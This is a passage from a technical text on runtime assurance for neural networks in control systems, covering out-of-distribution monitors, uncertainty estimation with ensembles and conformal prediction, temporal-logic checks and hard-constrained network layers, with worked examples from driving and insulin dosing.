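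The team ran 108 drives with rain within the training range and 92 with heavier rain. With the settings in the table, every monitor detected all 92 and gave no false alarms. Delay is measured from the moment the rain exceeded the training range.

| Monitor | Average delay (seconds) | Median running time per frame (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0.97 | 31.4 |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 0.92 | 64.7 |
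| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions, with saliency map | 1.19 | 36.5 |
| SVDD, window of 10 frames | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| SVDD, window of 20 frames | 0.66 | 2.3 |

The SVDD monitor was faster in both respects. The autoencoder with 20 reconstructions took longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, so it could not have kept up with the camera even on the desktop computer with a graphics card used in the test. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds. Some delay is unavoidable in this test because, when the rain has only just passed the training range, the images look almost the same as before and the distance estimate is still accurate.

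The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it may seem. The team searched for thresholds that gave few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same drives. The 108 familiar drives lasted only about seven seconds each, or less than 13 minutes in total. Even without the threshold search, no false alarms in that time would be consistent with an average of one every four or five minutes.

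In a second simulation, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers directly from camera images. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the alarm correctly identified an unusual input that did not cause a crash.

The third test used recordings from real roads. The team trained a network and its monitors on one drive in cloudy weather, mostly on freeways, and tested them on a residential area in sunshine. In most settings, the monitors detected all 50 unfamiliar sequences and gave no false alarms in 50 familiar ones. Detection took about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds, partly because the camera recorded only seven frames per second. It was probably easier because both the weather and the type of road changed. The team had also shuffled the frames of the single training drive before choosing the calibration set.

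Results were weaker in a test on separate images. In slides titled *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes a monitor trained on airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, with people as the unfamiliar class. The AUC was about 0.85, so the monitor would rank a random image of a known class as stranger than a random image of a person about 15% of the time. With separate images, evidence can't build up over successive frames, and a person near a runway may change only a small part of the picture.

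*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites later extensions of conformal detectors to time series, missing data and calibration sets that contain outliers. Such outliers limit how small a p-value can become. If three of 99 calibration examples have extremely high scores by mistake, almost every new input will have a p-value of at least 0.04, however strange it is.

### Using features from pretrained models

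Some newer monitors take their features from a vision-language model, which developers have trained on a very large collection of images and captions. The model turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *u*(*x*) and a piece of text *t* into a list *v*(*t*) of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

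$$\text{sim}(x, t) = \frac{u(x)^{\top} v(t)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(t)\rVert}$$

Engineers can write one set of descriptions for familiar conditions, such as "a dry road in daylight", and another for unfamiliar ones, such as "a flooded road". The monitor raises an alarm if the image matches an unfamiliar description better than any familiar one. Engineers don't need photographs of floods from the car's own camera, but they do need to anticipate flooding so that they can include a description of it.

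Engineers can avoid writing descriptions by using one of the distance scores to compare the general features *u*(*x*) with those of the driving network's training images. General features may preserve information about an object that the driving network's own features discard, such as the overturned lorry. They may also respond to differences that do not affect driving, such as an unusual building beside the road.

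The pretrained model can also be insensitive to changes that affect the driving network. If someone mounts the camera at a slightly different angle, the same captions still describe its images, so the features may barely change, but the driving network's distance estimates could become wrong. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor on such changes, even if the pretrained model has learned from far more images.

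## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

A monitor that compares inputs with the training data scores how unusual each input is, but a controller cannot convert that score into a safe dose or distance. An insulin pump needs an estimate, in mg/dL, of how far glucose might fall below the forecast. A small dose may be reasonable if a forecast of 110 mg/dL could be wrong by 10, but dangerous if it could be wrong by 60. Several methods are designed to produce such an estimate for each prediction.

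### Noise in the process and gaps in the data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process or the sensor, so identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, since limited data leave many possible functions that fit. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the right function, the total variance of the outcome is the sum of the two:

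$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

Only the second term should grow just because an input is unfamiliar. A glucose sensor doesn't become noisier because its wearer was absent from the training data, but the functions that fit that data can differ more the further an input is from it. Some unfamiliar conditions do add noise, as fog does for a camera, but a network trained without examples of fog has no data from which to estimate how much.

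The division also depends on what the model can observe. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, unrecorded exercise appears as noise in a glucose forecaster's data. More records of the same kind won't reduce that noise, but adding an activity sensor might.

### Training several networks

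Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple way to estimate both terms. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm increases the loss wherever the variance is large. The network therefore learns to predict larger variances where the errors in the training data are larger.

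Engineers then train several networks on the same data, five by default, with different starting parameters and a different order of examples. The prediction is the average of the means, $\mu_*$. The variance of the combined prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

where *M* is the number of networks. The first term estimates the noise and the second measures how much the networks disagree.

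Suppose three networks forecast glucose, and each gives a noise variance of 144, or a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL.

| Input | Three forecasts (mg/dL) | Noise variance | Variance between forecasts | Combined standard deviation (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 140, 150, 160 | 144 | 67 | 14.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 90, 150, 210 | 144 | 2,400 | 50.4 |

The average forecast is 150 in both rows, so a controller that received only the average could not tell them apart.

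An ensemble of five takes five times as much computing and storage as one network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one set of parameters. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The software runs the same input through the network many times, each time with different units off, and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty about the model.

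They derived this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which calculates how probable each set of parameters is given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that engineers often choose the share of units to switch off without reference to the data. A sensible estimate of missing knowledge has to depend on how much data there is. The method saves storage but not time, because each extra run takes as long as running another network.

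### Estimating both terms in one pass

A car's computer may have no time for repeated runs. Evidential methods train one network to output both kinds of uncertainty at once. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the network outputs four numbers: the prediction γ, and ν, α and β, which describe how uncertain the mean and variance are. The two terms are then

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{missing knowledge} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

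The number ν works like a count of imaginary observations, so a low ν should indicate an unfamiliar input.

However, the data do not determine ν, because the main part of the loss depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 4, for example, ν = 2 and β = 432 give a noise variance of 144 and a missing-knowledge variance of 72, while ν = 0.5 and β = 216 swap the two variances. Both pairs give the same distribution of outcomes, so they fit every possible dataset equally well.

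The choice between them depends on a penalty added during training, equal to the size of the error multiplied by 2ν + α. This penalty always favours the smaller ν, whatever the true noise is. Minimising it completely would push ν towards zero and label nearly all the uncertainty as missing knowledge. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites an analysis that found a degenerate solution of this kind, and concludes that the method's good results probably come from how training happens to proceed. The ratio of the two terms is therefore weak evidence about whether an input is unfamiliar.

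### Calibration on distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

They measured calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about each of 1,000 images and classifies 750 correctly, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels of confidence. The table gives its median and upper quartile across the distorted test sets, in percentage points.

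| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, scores rescaled on undistorted images | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased. Rescaling the scores worked well on ordinary test images, but much of the benefit disappeared on strongly distorted ones. The ensembles remained the most reliable, and five networks were enough for most of the improvement. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

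The ranking was less clear on other data. In predicting clicks on advertisements, dropout had a lower median calibration error than the ensemble. In a test on bacterial DNA that included types missing from the training data, even the best method was correct on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

These tests did not involve physical control. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call ensembles the gold standard. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, they also give top ratings to some single-network methods that measure distance from the training data. These methods need much less computation to run than ensembles.

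### When all the networks make the same mistake

An ensemble's disagreement is useful only if its networks make different errors. For example, three glucose networks trained on records that omit meals, where insulin appears to raise glucose, might forecast 109, 110 and 111 mg/dL for a person at 60 mg/dL who receives five units of insulin. The standard deviation is 0.8 mg/dL, but the true value an hour later is 35 mg/dL. Training 100 networks on these records would not help, because the error comes from the data they share.

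The networks can also share an error because they extrapolate in the same way. Suppose three copies of the valve model continue in straight lines with slopes of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. For a fully open valve, they predict 146%, 150% and 154% of the pump's capacity. They disagree more than they would near the data, but the standard deviation is only 3.3 points, while their average is at least 50 points too high.

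Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, split a network's expected error into noise, variance and bias. Variance is how much predictions change from one training run or dataset to another, and bias is the error that remains in their average. An ensemble can measure only variance. It misses part of that too, because its networks are all trained on the same dataset and so do not show how a different sample would have changed them.

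An ensemble can also mistake model bias for noise in the data. In one experiment, an ensemble was trained on an artificial curve that was hard to learn on the left, where the data contained almost no noise. The networks all missed the curve there in a similar way. Because each network's variance output had learned to follow its errors, the ensemble gave a high estimate of noise and a low estimate of missing knowledge, when the opposite was true. A monitor that used only the estimate of missing knowledge would have raised no alarm in the region where more data or a better model was most needed.

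The networks in an ensemble can also be too similar on real data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process data about connected points, such as traffic sensors along roads. Independently trained networks made very similar predictions, and they kept agreeing under covariate shift even as their errors grew. The ensemble then improved the loss by less than 3%. On PEMS, a traffic dataset, another type of model did better by estimating much higher uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

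*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, likewise warns that highly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates around a wrong prediction. Engineers therefore have to check that the networks disagree more on shifted data. A possible remedy is Haußmann and colleagues' repulsive ensemble, which adds a term to the loss that pushes the networks apart. This can reveal more of the functions that fit the data, but if the data rule out the true function, all the networks will still be wrong.

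### Searching a whole domain for disagreement

Random test inputs may miss the places where networks disagree most. Amir and colleagues therefore used formal verification, which can prove a statement about every input in a range. They apply it before deployment to choose which networks to use. For two networks $N_1$ and $N_2$ and a domain Ψ of possible inputs, they calculate the largest disagreement

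$$\max_{x \in \Psi}\; d\big(N_1(x), N_2(x)\big)$$

where *d* measures the distance between two outputs. A program called a verifier checks whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least a given amount. It either finds such an input or proves that none exists. Repeating the check with larger or smaller amounts narrows down the maximum.

Each network's disagreement score is the average of its maximum disagreements with each of the other networks. The procedure removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats until the remaining networks have similar scores. It relies on the assumption that good networks resemble one another, while bad ones make different mistakes.

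The team tested this on three control tasks and one arithmetic task. In Cartpole, the network balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, it drives a car out of a valley. In Aurora, it controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In the arithmetic task, it adds two of ten input numbers. All the networks did well under training conditions.

| Task | New conditions | Networks at the start | Of these, bad in the new conditions | Networks kept | Bad networks kept |
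|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Positions up to 10 from the centre, instead of 2.4 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Start and goal farther away, initial speed in the wrong direction | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Aurora | Initial sending rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, instead of 1.5 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | Inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, instead of −10 and 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

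Some of these results could be luck. Choosing five networks at random would avoid all the bad ones about 18% of the time for Mountain Car, but only 1.8% of the time for Cartpole and about one time in 60,000 for all four tasks together. The arithmetic test was also easier than it looks, because its pool contained the five best and five worst of 50 networks and left out the mediocre ones.

Ways of measuring disagreement that needed less computation worked less well. For Cartpole, the team formed all 560 possible ensembles of three networks and compared their variance on 10,000 random inputs from the new domain. The ensemble with the lowest variance contained a bad network. Estimating the maximum disagreement from 1,000 random inputs also left bad networks in the Mountain Car group and in one of the two Aurora groups.

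Verification takes far more computation. Cartpole needed 48,000 checks, each with a limit of 12 hours. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with network size, and exact verifiers handle only piecewise-linear networks. Engineers also have to describe the domain as ranges of input values, which is simple for a cart's position but very hard for camera images of unfamiliar streets.

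The procedure also discards good networks, including seven of the 12 in Mountain Car, and does not guarantee that the ones it keeps are correct. If all the candidates had learned from the glucose records without meals, it would favour those that agreed most closely on the wrong effect of insulin.

### Intervals from held-out errors

Unlike ensembles and dropout, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often the true value lies within its intervals, and it works with any network. It uses the same ranking argument as the conformal p-values for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but applies it to prediction errors.

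Suppose engineers hold back the records of 20 randomly chosen people and make one forecast for each. They calculate the residual, the absolute difference between the forecast and the true glucose, and sort the results in mg/dL:

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24, 28, 33, 41

For an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, they take the residual at position

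$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where *n* is the number of residuals and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, *k* is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th residual is 33, so a forecast of 150 gets an interval from 117 to 183.

As with the p-values, the guarantee requires the 20 people and the new person to be exchangeable. The new residual is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so the probability that it is among the lowest 19 is 19/21, or 90.5%. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces wide intervals. For 99% coverage, *k* would be 21, but there are only 20 residuals, so no finite interval is possible, and engineers would need at least 99 residuals to get one.

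The 90.5% is an average over possible sets of 20 people. With any one set, the true coverage typically differs from that average by about six percentage points, compared with about one point for sets of 1,000. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of input. If 6% of readings are low, as in the data of Kushner and colleagues, the intervals could miss the true value for every low reading and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 95.7% of the others.

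Engineers can make the interval's width vary by dividing each residual by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting. If the chosen value is 2, the earlier forecasts of 150 get intervals of ±29 for the familiar input and ±101 for the unfamiliar one. But if the networks agree on a wrong answer, the interval will be narrow. Haußmann and colleagues note that conformal prediction does not control what happens outside the range of the calibration data.

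### Keeping coverage under shift

If the pump's new users differ from the 20 people, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if all errors are twice as large for the new group, an interval of ±33 covers only cases where the original error would have been at most 16.5, which is true of 13 of the 20 residuals. Coverage falls from about 90% to about 65%, but the interval stays the same width, so its width doesn't show the drop.

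Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

the ratio of how common the input is in the new and old conditions. The half-width of the interval is the smallest residual *q* for which

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big)$$

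where $R_i$ is the residual of calibration example *i*.

Suppose a quarter of the original population had recently exercised, including five of the 20 people, and those five had residuals of 15, 24, 28, 33 and 41. In the new group, half have exercised, so each of these five residuals gets a weight of 3 and each of the other 15 gets a weight of 1, for a total of 30. A new person who has exercised adds 3, bringing the total weight to 33, and a 90% interval must cover 29.7 of it. Residuals up to 33 have a total weight of only 27, so the interval has to widen to ±41. If three-quarters of the new group had exercised, the ratio of the weights would be 9 to 1, and the five residuals would be too few to give a finite 90% interval for someone who had exercised.

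This method guarantees the chosen coverage only if the weights are exactly right and the relation between input and outcome has not changed, so it cannot correct for a patient whose response to insulin has weakened. It also requires every kind of new input to have been possible in the old conditions, which excludes the most unfamiliar inputs. Engineers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

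Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to know anything about the shift. Their method adjusts the intended error rate after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the next error rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the interval. A hit raises the rate to 0.1005.

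If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method makes the interval infinitely wide, so the next prediction cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. These rules keep $\alpha_t$ within a narrow range, and adding up the adjustments over *T* predictions gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

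This holds for any sequence of data, even if the process changes, but only for the long-run average. For a glucose forecast every five minutes, the limit on the right is 63 percentage points after a day, 9 after a week and 2 after 30 days. Starting from an error rate of 0.1, the intervals can miss the true value 23 times in a row before they become infinite, so every interval the controller uses could be wrong for almost two hours.

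The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. For a five-minute glucose forecast, the next sensor reading provides it. For a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian from camera images, the true distance is available only if another sensor, such as radar, measures it.

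## Checking outputs against known constraints, and building constraints in

Uncertainty estimates and monitors for unfamiliar inputs both depend on the data engineers have collected. Engineers also know facts about a process that hold regardless of the data, for example that a tank cannot gain more water than flows into it. They can check a network's outputs against such a constraint during operation, test the network against it beforehand, or design the network so that its outputs cannot violate the constraint.

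### Limits, balances and independent sensors

The simplest check is whether a forecast falls within a plausible range. Glucose sensors report values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and Kushner and colleagues treat 25 mg/dL as the largest reasonable change in five minutes. If the latest reading is 120, a forecast for half an hour later should be at least 40, the sensor's minimum, and at most 120 + 6 × 25 = 270. A monitor can check every forecast against these limits with very little computation, but they are so wide that they catch only gross errors.

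Conservation laws are often more useful because they link several outputs. Suppose a network forecasts a tank's average inflow, its average outflow and the change in its level over the next 100 seconds. If the tank has a base area *A*, the forecasts must satisfy

$$A\,\Delta h = (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

If a network forecasts an inflow of 5 litres per second and an outflow of 3 over 100 seconds, a tank with a base of 2 square metres should gain 200 litres and its level should rise by 10 cm. If the network forecasts a rise of 4 cm, 120 litres are missing and at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, but the check does not show which. The check needs a tolerance because good forecasts are never exact. If each flow forecast is typically off by 0.1 litres per second and the two errors are independent, the calculated rise is typically off by about 0.7 cm, so a tolerance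 of 2 cm would cause few false alarms.

Engineers can also compare a network's estimate with a reading from a different type of sensor. For example, a neural network using camera images and a radar can both estimate the distance to the car ahead, but sun glare affects only the camera. A second network using camera images is a weaker check, since networks trained on the same images can make the same error.

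Successive outputs should also be consistent with each other. Two forecasts for 12:30, one made at noon and one at 12:05, should be close unless the readings in between were unexpected. In the Tempe crash, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in under five seconds. A monitor that counted such changes could have raised an alarm without identifying the object.

### Rules about time

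Many plausibility rules include a time limit, such as how long two sensors may disagree. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating such rules exactly. Each rule is built from basic conditions of the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where *x*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t*. Engineers join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and add time operators. The operator $\Box_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between *a* and *b* seconds from now", and $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$ means "at least once between *a* and *b* seconds from now".

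The robustness ρ of a rule measures by how much the system satisfies or breaks it. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) defines the robustness of a basic condition as the value of *f*, and "not" reverses its sign. For the other operators, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the most common version, which takes minimums and maximums:

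$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t'), \qquad \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')$$

A positive value means the system satisfies the rule, a negative value means it breaks the rule, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the value is roughly how much the signal would have to change to reverse the result, as *GradSTL* (2025) explains.

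If a camera network and a radar should agree on a distance to within 2 metres, the basic condition is 2 − *d* ≥ 0, where *d* is their disagreement in metres.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement *d* | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Margin, 2 − *d* | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Largest margin from now until 0.2 seconds later | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | | |

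A strict rule requires agreement at every moment. Its robustness is the smallest margin, −1.0, so the trace breaks it by one metre. A more tolerant rule, $\Box_{[0,0.3]}\Diamond_{[0,0.2]}(d \le 2)$, requires that at every moment up to 0.3 seconds, the sensors agree at least once within the next 0.2 seconds. Its robustness is the smallest number in the last row, 0.9, so the trace satisfies this rule and would still satisfy it if every disagreement were up to 0.9 metres larger.

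The last two cells of that row are empty because they depend on readings after 0.5 seconds. A monitor in a moving car always has this problem with rules that depend on future readings, because it has only the readings so far. Engineers can instead require that the sensors agreed at least once in the last 0.2 seconds. The monitor can then check the rule at every moment, but the alarm comes no sooner, because both versions need three bad readings in a row.

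The size of the robustness value is less meaningful when a rule mixes units. If a car has a margin of 3 metres on distance and 2 metres per second on speed, the robustness of "both limits hold" is 2. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 7.2 and the robustness becomes 3. The rule still holds, but an alarm threshold other than zero would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

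Sometimes the monitor has to estimate the quantities in a rule from camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the robustness of each of a fixed set of basic rules about the past, and use conformal prediction to bound its errors. The same bound holds for any larger rule that combines the basic ones with minimums and maximums, because these operations never enlarge the largest error, so one calibration covers all these rules. For example, if every basic prediction is within 0.4 metres of the true value, a predicted robustness of 0.9 metres for a larger rule means that the rule holds with at least 0.5 metres to spare.

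A second version of their monitor predicts only the current quantities and builds up the history itself. This is easier to learn, but its bounds become too cautious for rules that depend on a long history. Both versions reached the intended coverage on Waymo driving data, but a distribution shift could remove the guarantee, as with other conformal methods.

Checking such rules can be fast enough for a control loop. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor for a probabilistic form of the logic, in which a rule can require a limit to hold with at least a certain probability. The monitor took less than a millisecond in tests that included automated driving and medical devices.

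### Testing how a network responds

Some constraints concern how an output should respond to an input, so engineers have to check them by running the network on inputs they choose. The project summary *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data Driven Models for Cyber Physical Systems* gives two for a model of a car: braking must never increase the speed, and the speed must never increase on a flat road when neither the throttle nor the brakes are applied. Engineers test the first by adding braking to a recorded situation, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the predictions with and without it. The added-insulin test for glucose forecasters works the same way.

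An even simpler test uses a case with a known answer. A car at rest with no throttle should stay at rest, by Newton's first law. Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models*, ran this test on a network trained on recordings of a real vehicle, and it failed. An average error can easily hide such a mistake. If the network predicts that a stationary car moves 2 cm at each step, the error is tiny compared with the distance a moving car covers, but it adds up to 40 cm after 20 steps.

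Tests like these can show that a network breaks a constraint, but a network that passes could still break it on an untested input. To rule that out, engineers need a method that covers a whole range of inputs at once.

### Sending whole ranges through a network

Range propagation calculates limits on each neuron's output from the limits on its inputs, layer by layer. Consider an invented network with two neurons that forecasts glucose from the current level *g*, between 40 and 400 mg/dL, and a new insulin dose *u*, between 0 and 1 unit:

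$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(g - 20u), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(80 - g + 10u), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2$$

The input to the first neuron lies between 40 − 20 = 20 and 400, so this neuron is always on. The input to the second lies between 80 − 400 = −320 and 80 − 40 + 10 = 50, so it may be on or off, and its output lies between 0 and 50. The forecast must therefore lie between 20 and 400 + 3 × 50 = 550. These limits are valid but looser than the true range of 70 to 400, because the first neuron's output is highest when glucose is high and the second's when glucose is low.

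The same calculation can prove or refute that insulin never raises the forecast. When only the first neuron is on, each unit of insulin changes the forecast by −20. When both are on, it changes it by −20 + 3 × 10 = +10. Over the full range the second neuron may be in either state, so nothing is proved yet. Splitting the range helps:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Input to the second neuron | Effect of one unit of insulin | Result |
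|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 400 | Never above 0, so it is off | −20 | Proved |
| 40 to just under 80 | Always above 0, so it is on | +10 | Refuted |
| 80 to 90 | Depends on the dose | Either | Needs further splitting |

At a glucose level of 60, for example, the network forecasts 120 without insulin and 130 with one unit. A test that used only high glucose readings, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, would have found nothing wrong with this network.

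Kushner and colleagues automate the search by placing two copies of a network side by side. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one gets up to 0.1 units more insulin at one point in the history. A solver then looks for the largest difference between the two outputs. It has to account for the shared inputs, because bounding each copy of the invented network separately, between 20 and 550, would show only that the difference lies between −530 and 530. With shared inputs and a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, the solver finds the exact maximum of 1 mg/dL.

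Exact answers are feasible for small networks. The simplest network in that study had 16 hidden neurons, which can be on or off in at most 65,536 combinations, but each additional neuron doubles that number. Larger networks usually need looser limits. A proof based on loose limits is still valid, but an apparent violation may not be real, and running the network on the suspicious input shows whether it is.

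In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar similarly combine two controllers into one network to measure how far the same plant's behaviour could differ under each. Engineers could use this to decide whether a compressed copy of a controller can safely replace the original.

Sometimes the design of the network makes the search unnecessary. Increasing an input can never raise the output of a ReLU network if the product of the weights along every path from that input to the output is zero or negative. In the invented network, the path from insulin through the first neuron meets this condition, with a product of −20, but the path through the second does not, with a product of 10 × 3 = +30. Kushner and colleagues used this principle to build their constrained network. They kept the paths for glucose and insulin separate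 in the first layer, so that the glucose weights could take any sign. During training, they reset any insulin weight with the wrong sign to zero.

If we reset the 10 to zero, the invented network still forecasts a recovery from 60 to 120 without insulin, but one unit now lowers that forecast to 100. The rule is stricter than necessary. If the second neuron's output weight had been 1 instead of 3, insulin would have lowered the forecast everywhere, even though one path broke the rule.

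### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The most flexible way to teach a network a constraint is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{size of the violation}$$

Training then looks for a compromise. Suppose a flow meter reads 3% too high, so the records give a flow of 103% of a pump's capacity when the true flow is 100%. If the loss uses squared errors and squared violations, the best prediction is

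$$y = 100 + \frac{3}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 the network predicts 101.5%, and with λ = 9 it predicts 100.3%. No finite value of λ removes the violation completely, and a very large λ can make training unstable.

A more serious problem is that the penalty is calculated only on the training inputs. *HardNet++* (2026) notes that penalties generally cannot guarantee that outputs meet the constraint, particularly for inputs outside the training distribution, where prediction errors also tend to be largest. Since a penalty needs no measured outcome, engineers can add invented inputs from regions without data. This helps at those inputs but gives little assurance about the network's behaviour between them.

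### Projecting outputs onto the allowed set

A projection layer enforces a constraint by replacing the network's raw output $\hat y$ with the nearest output that the constraint allows. Grid software repairs infeasible set-points in the same way, but engineers can train the network with the projection layer in place, so that it learns to give outputs that are good after the correction.

For a single linear limit $a^\top y \le b$, the answer has a simple formula:

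$$\tilde y = \hat y - a\,\frac{\max(0,\; a^\top \hat y - b)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a pump with a capacity of 100 supplies two pipes, and the network predicts flows of 70 and 50. The total is 20 too high, so the layer subtracts 10 from each and returns 60 and 40. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a layer of this kind, called HardNet, and notes that with enough neurons, the network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraint.

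*Pinet* (2025) extends the approach to convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, and lets the limits change with the situation. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the error if the true value satisfies the constraint.

Many physical limits are not convex. A car's tyres limit the product of its squared speed and the sharpness of its turn, so a fast gentle curve and a slow tight one are both possible, but the average of the two may not be. Projection then has no simple formula. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) finds a feasible output step by step with a version of Newton's method. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) adds constraints on rates of change, but calls solving the projection to optimality "not trivial and computationally expensive".

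The guarantee for nonlinear constraints is therefore conditional. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) lists the assumptions behind its projection, including that no constraint is redundant near the states of interest. If this assumption fails, the projection no longer has a well-defined answer. One suggested fallback is a soft penalty, which again allows outputs to violate the constraints. A solver that runs out of time can also return an output that breaks the constraint, so the software has to check the result before using it.

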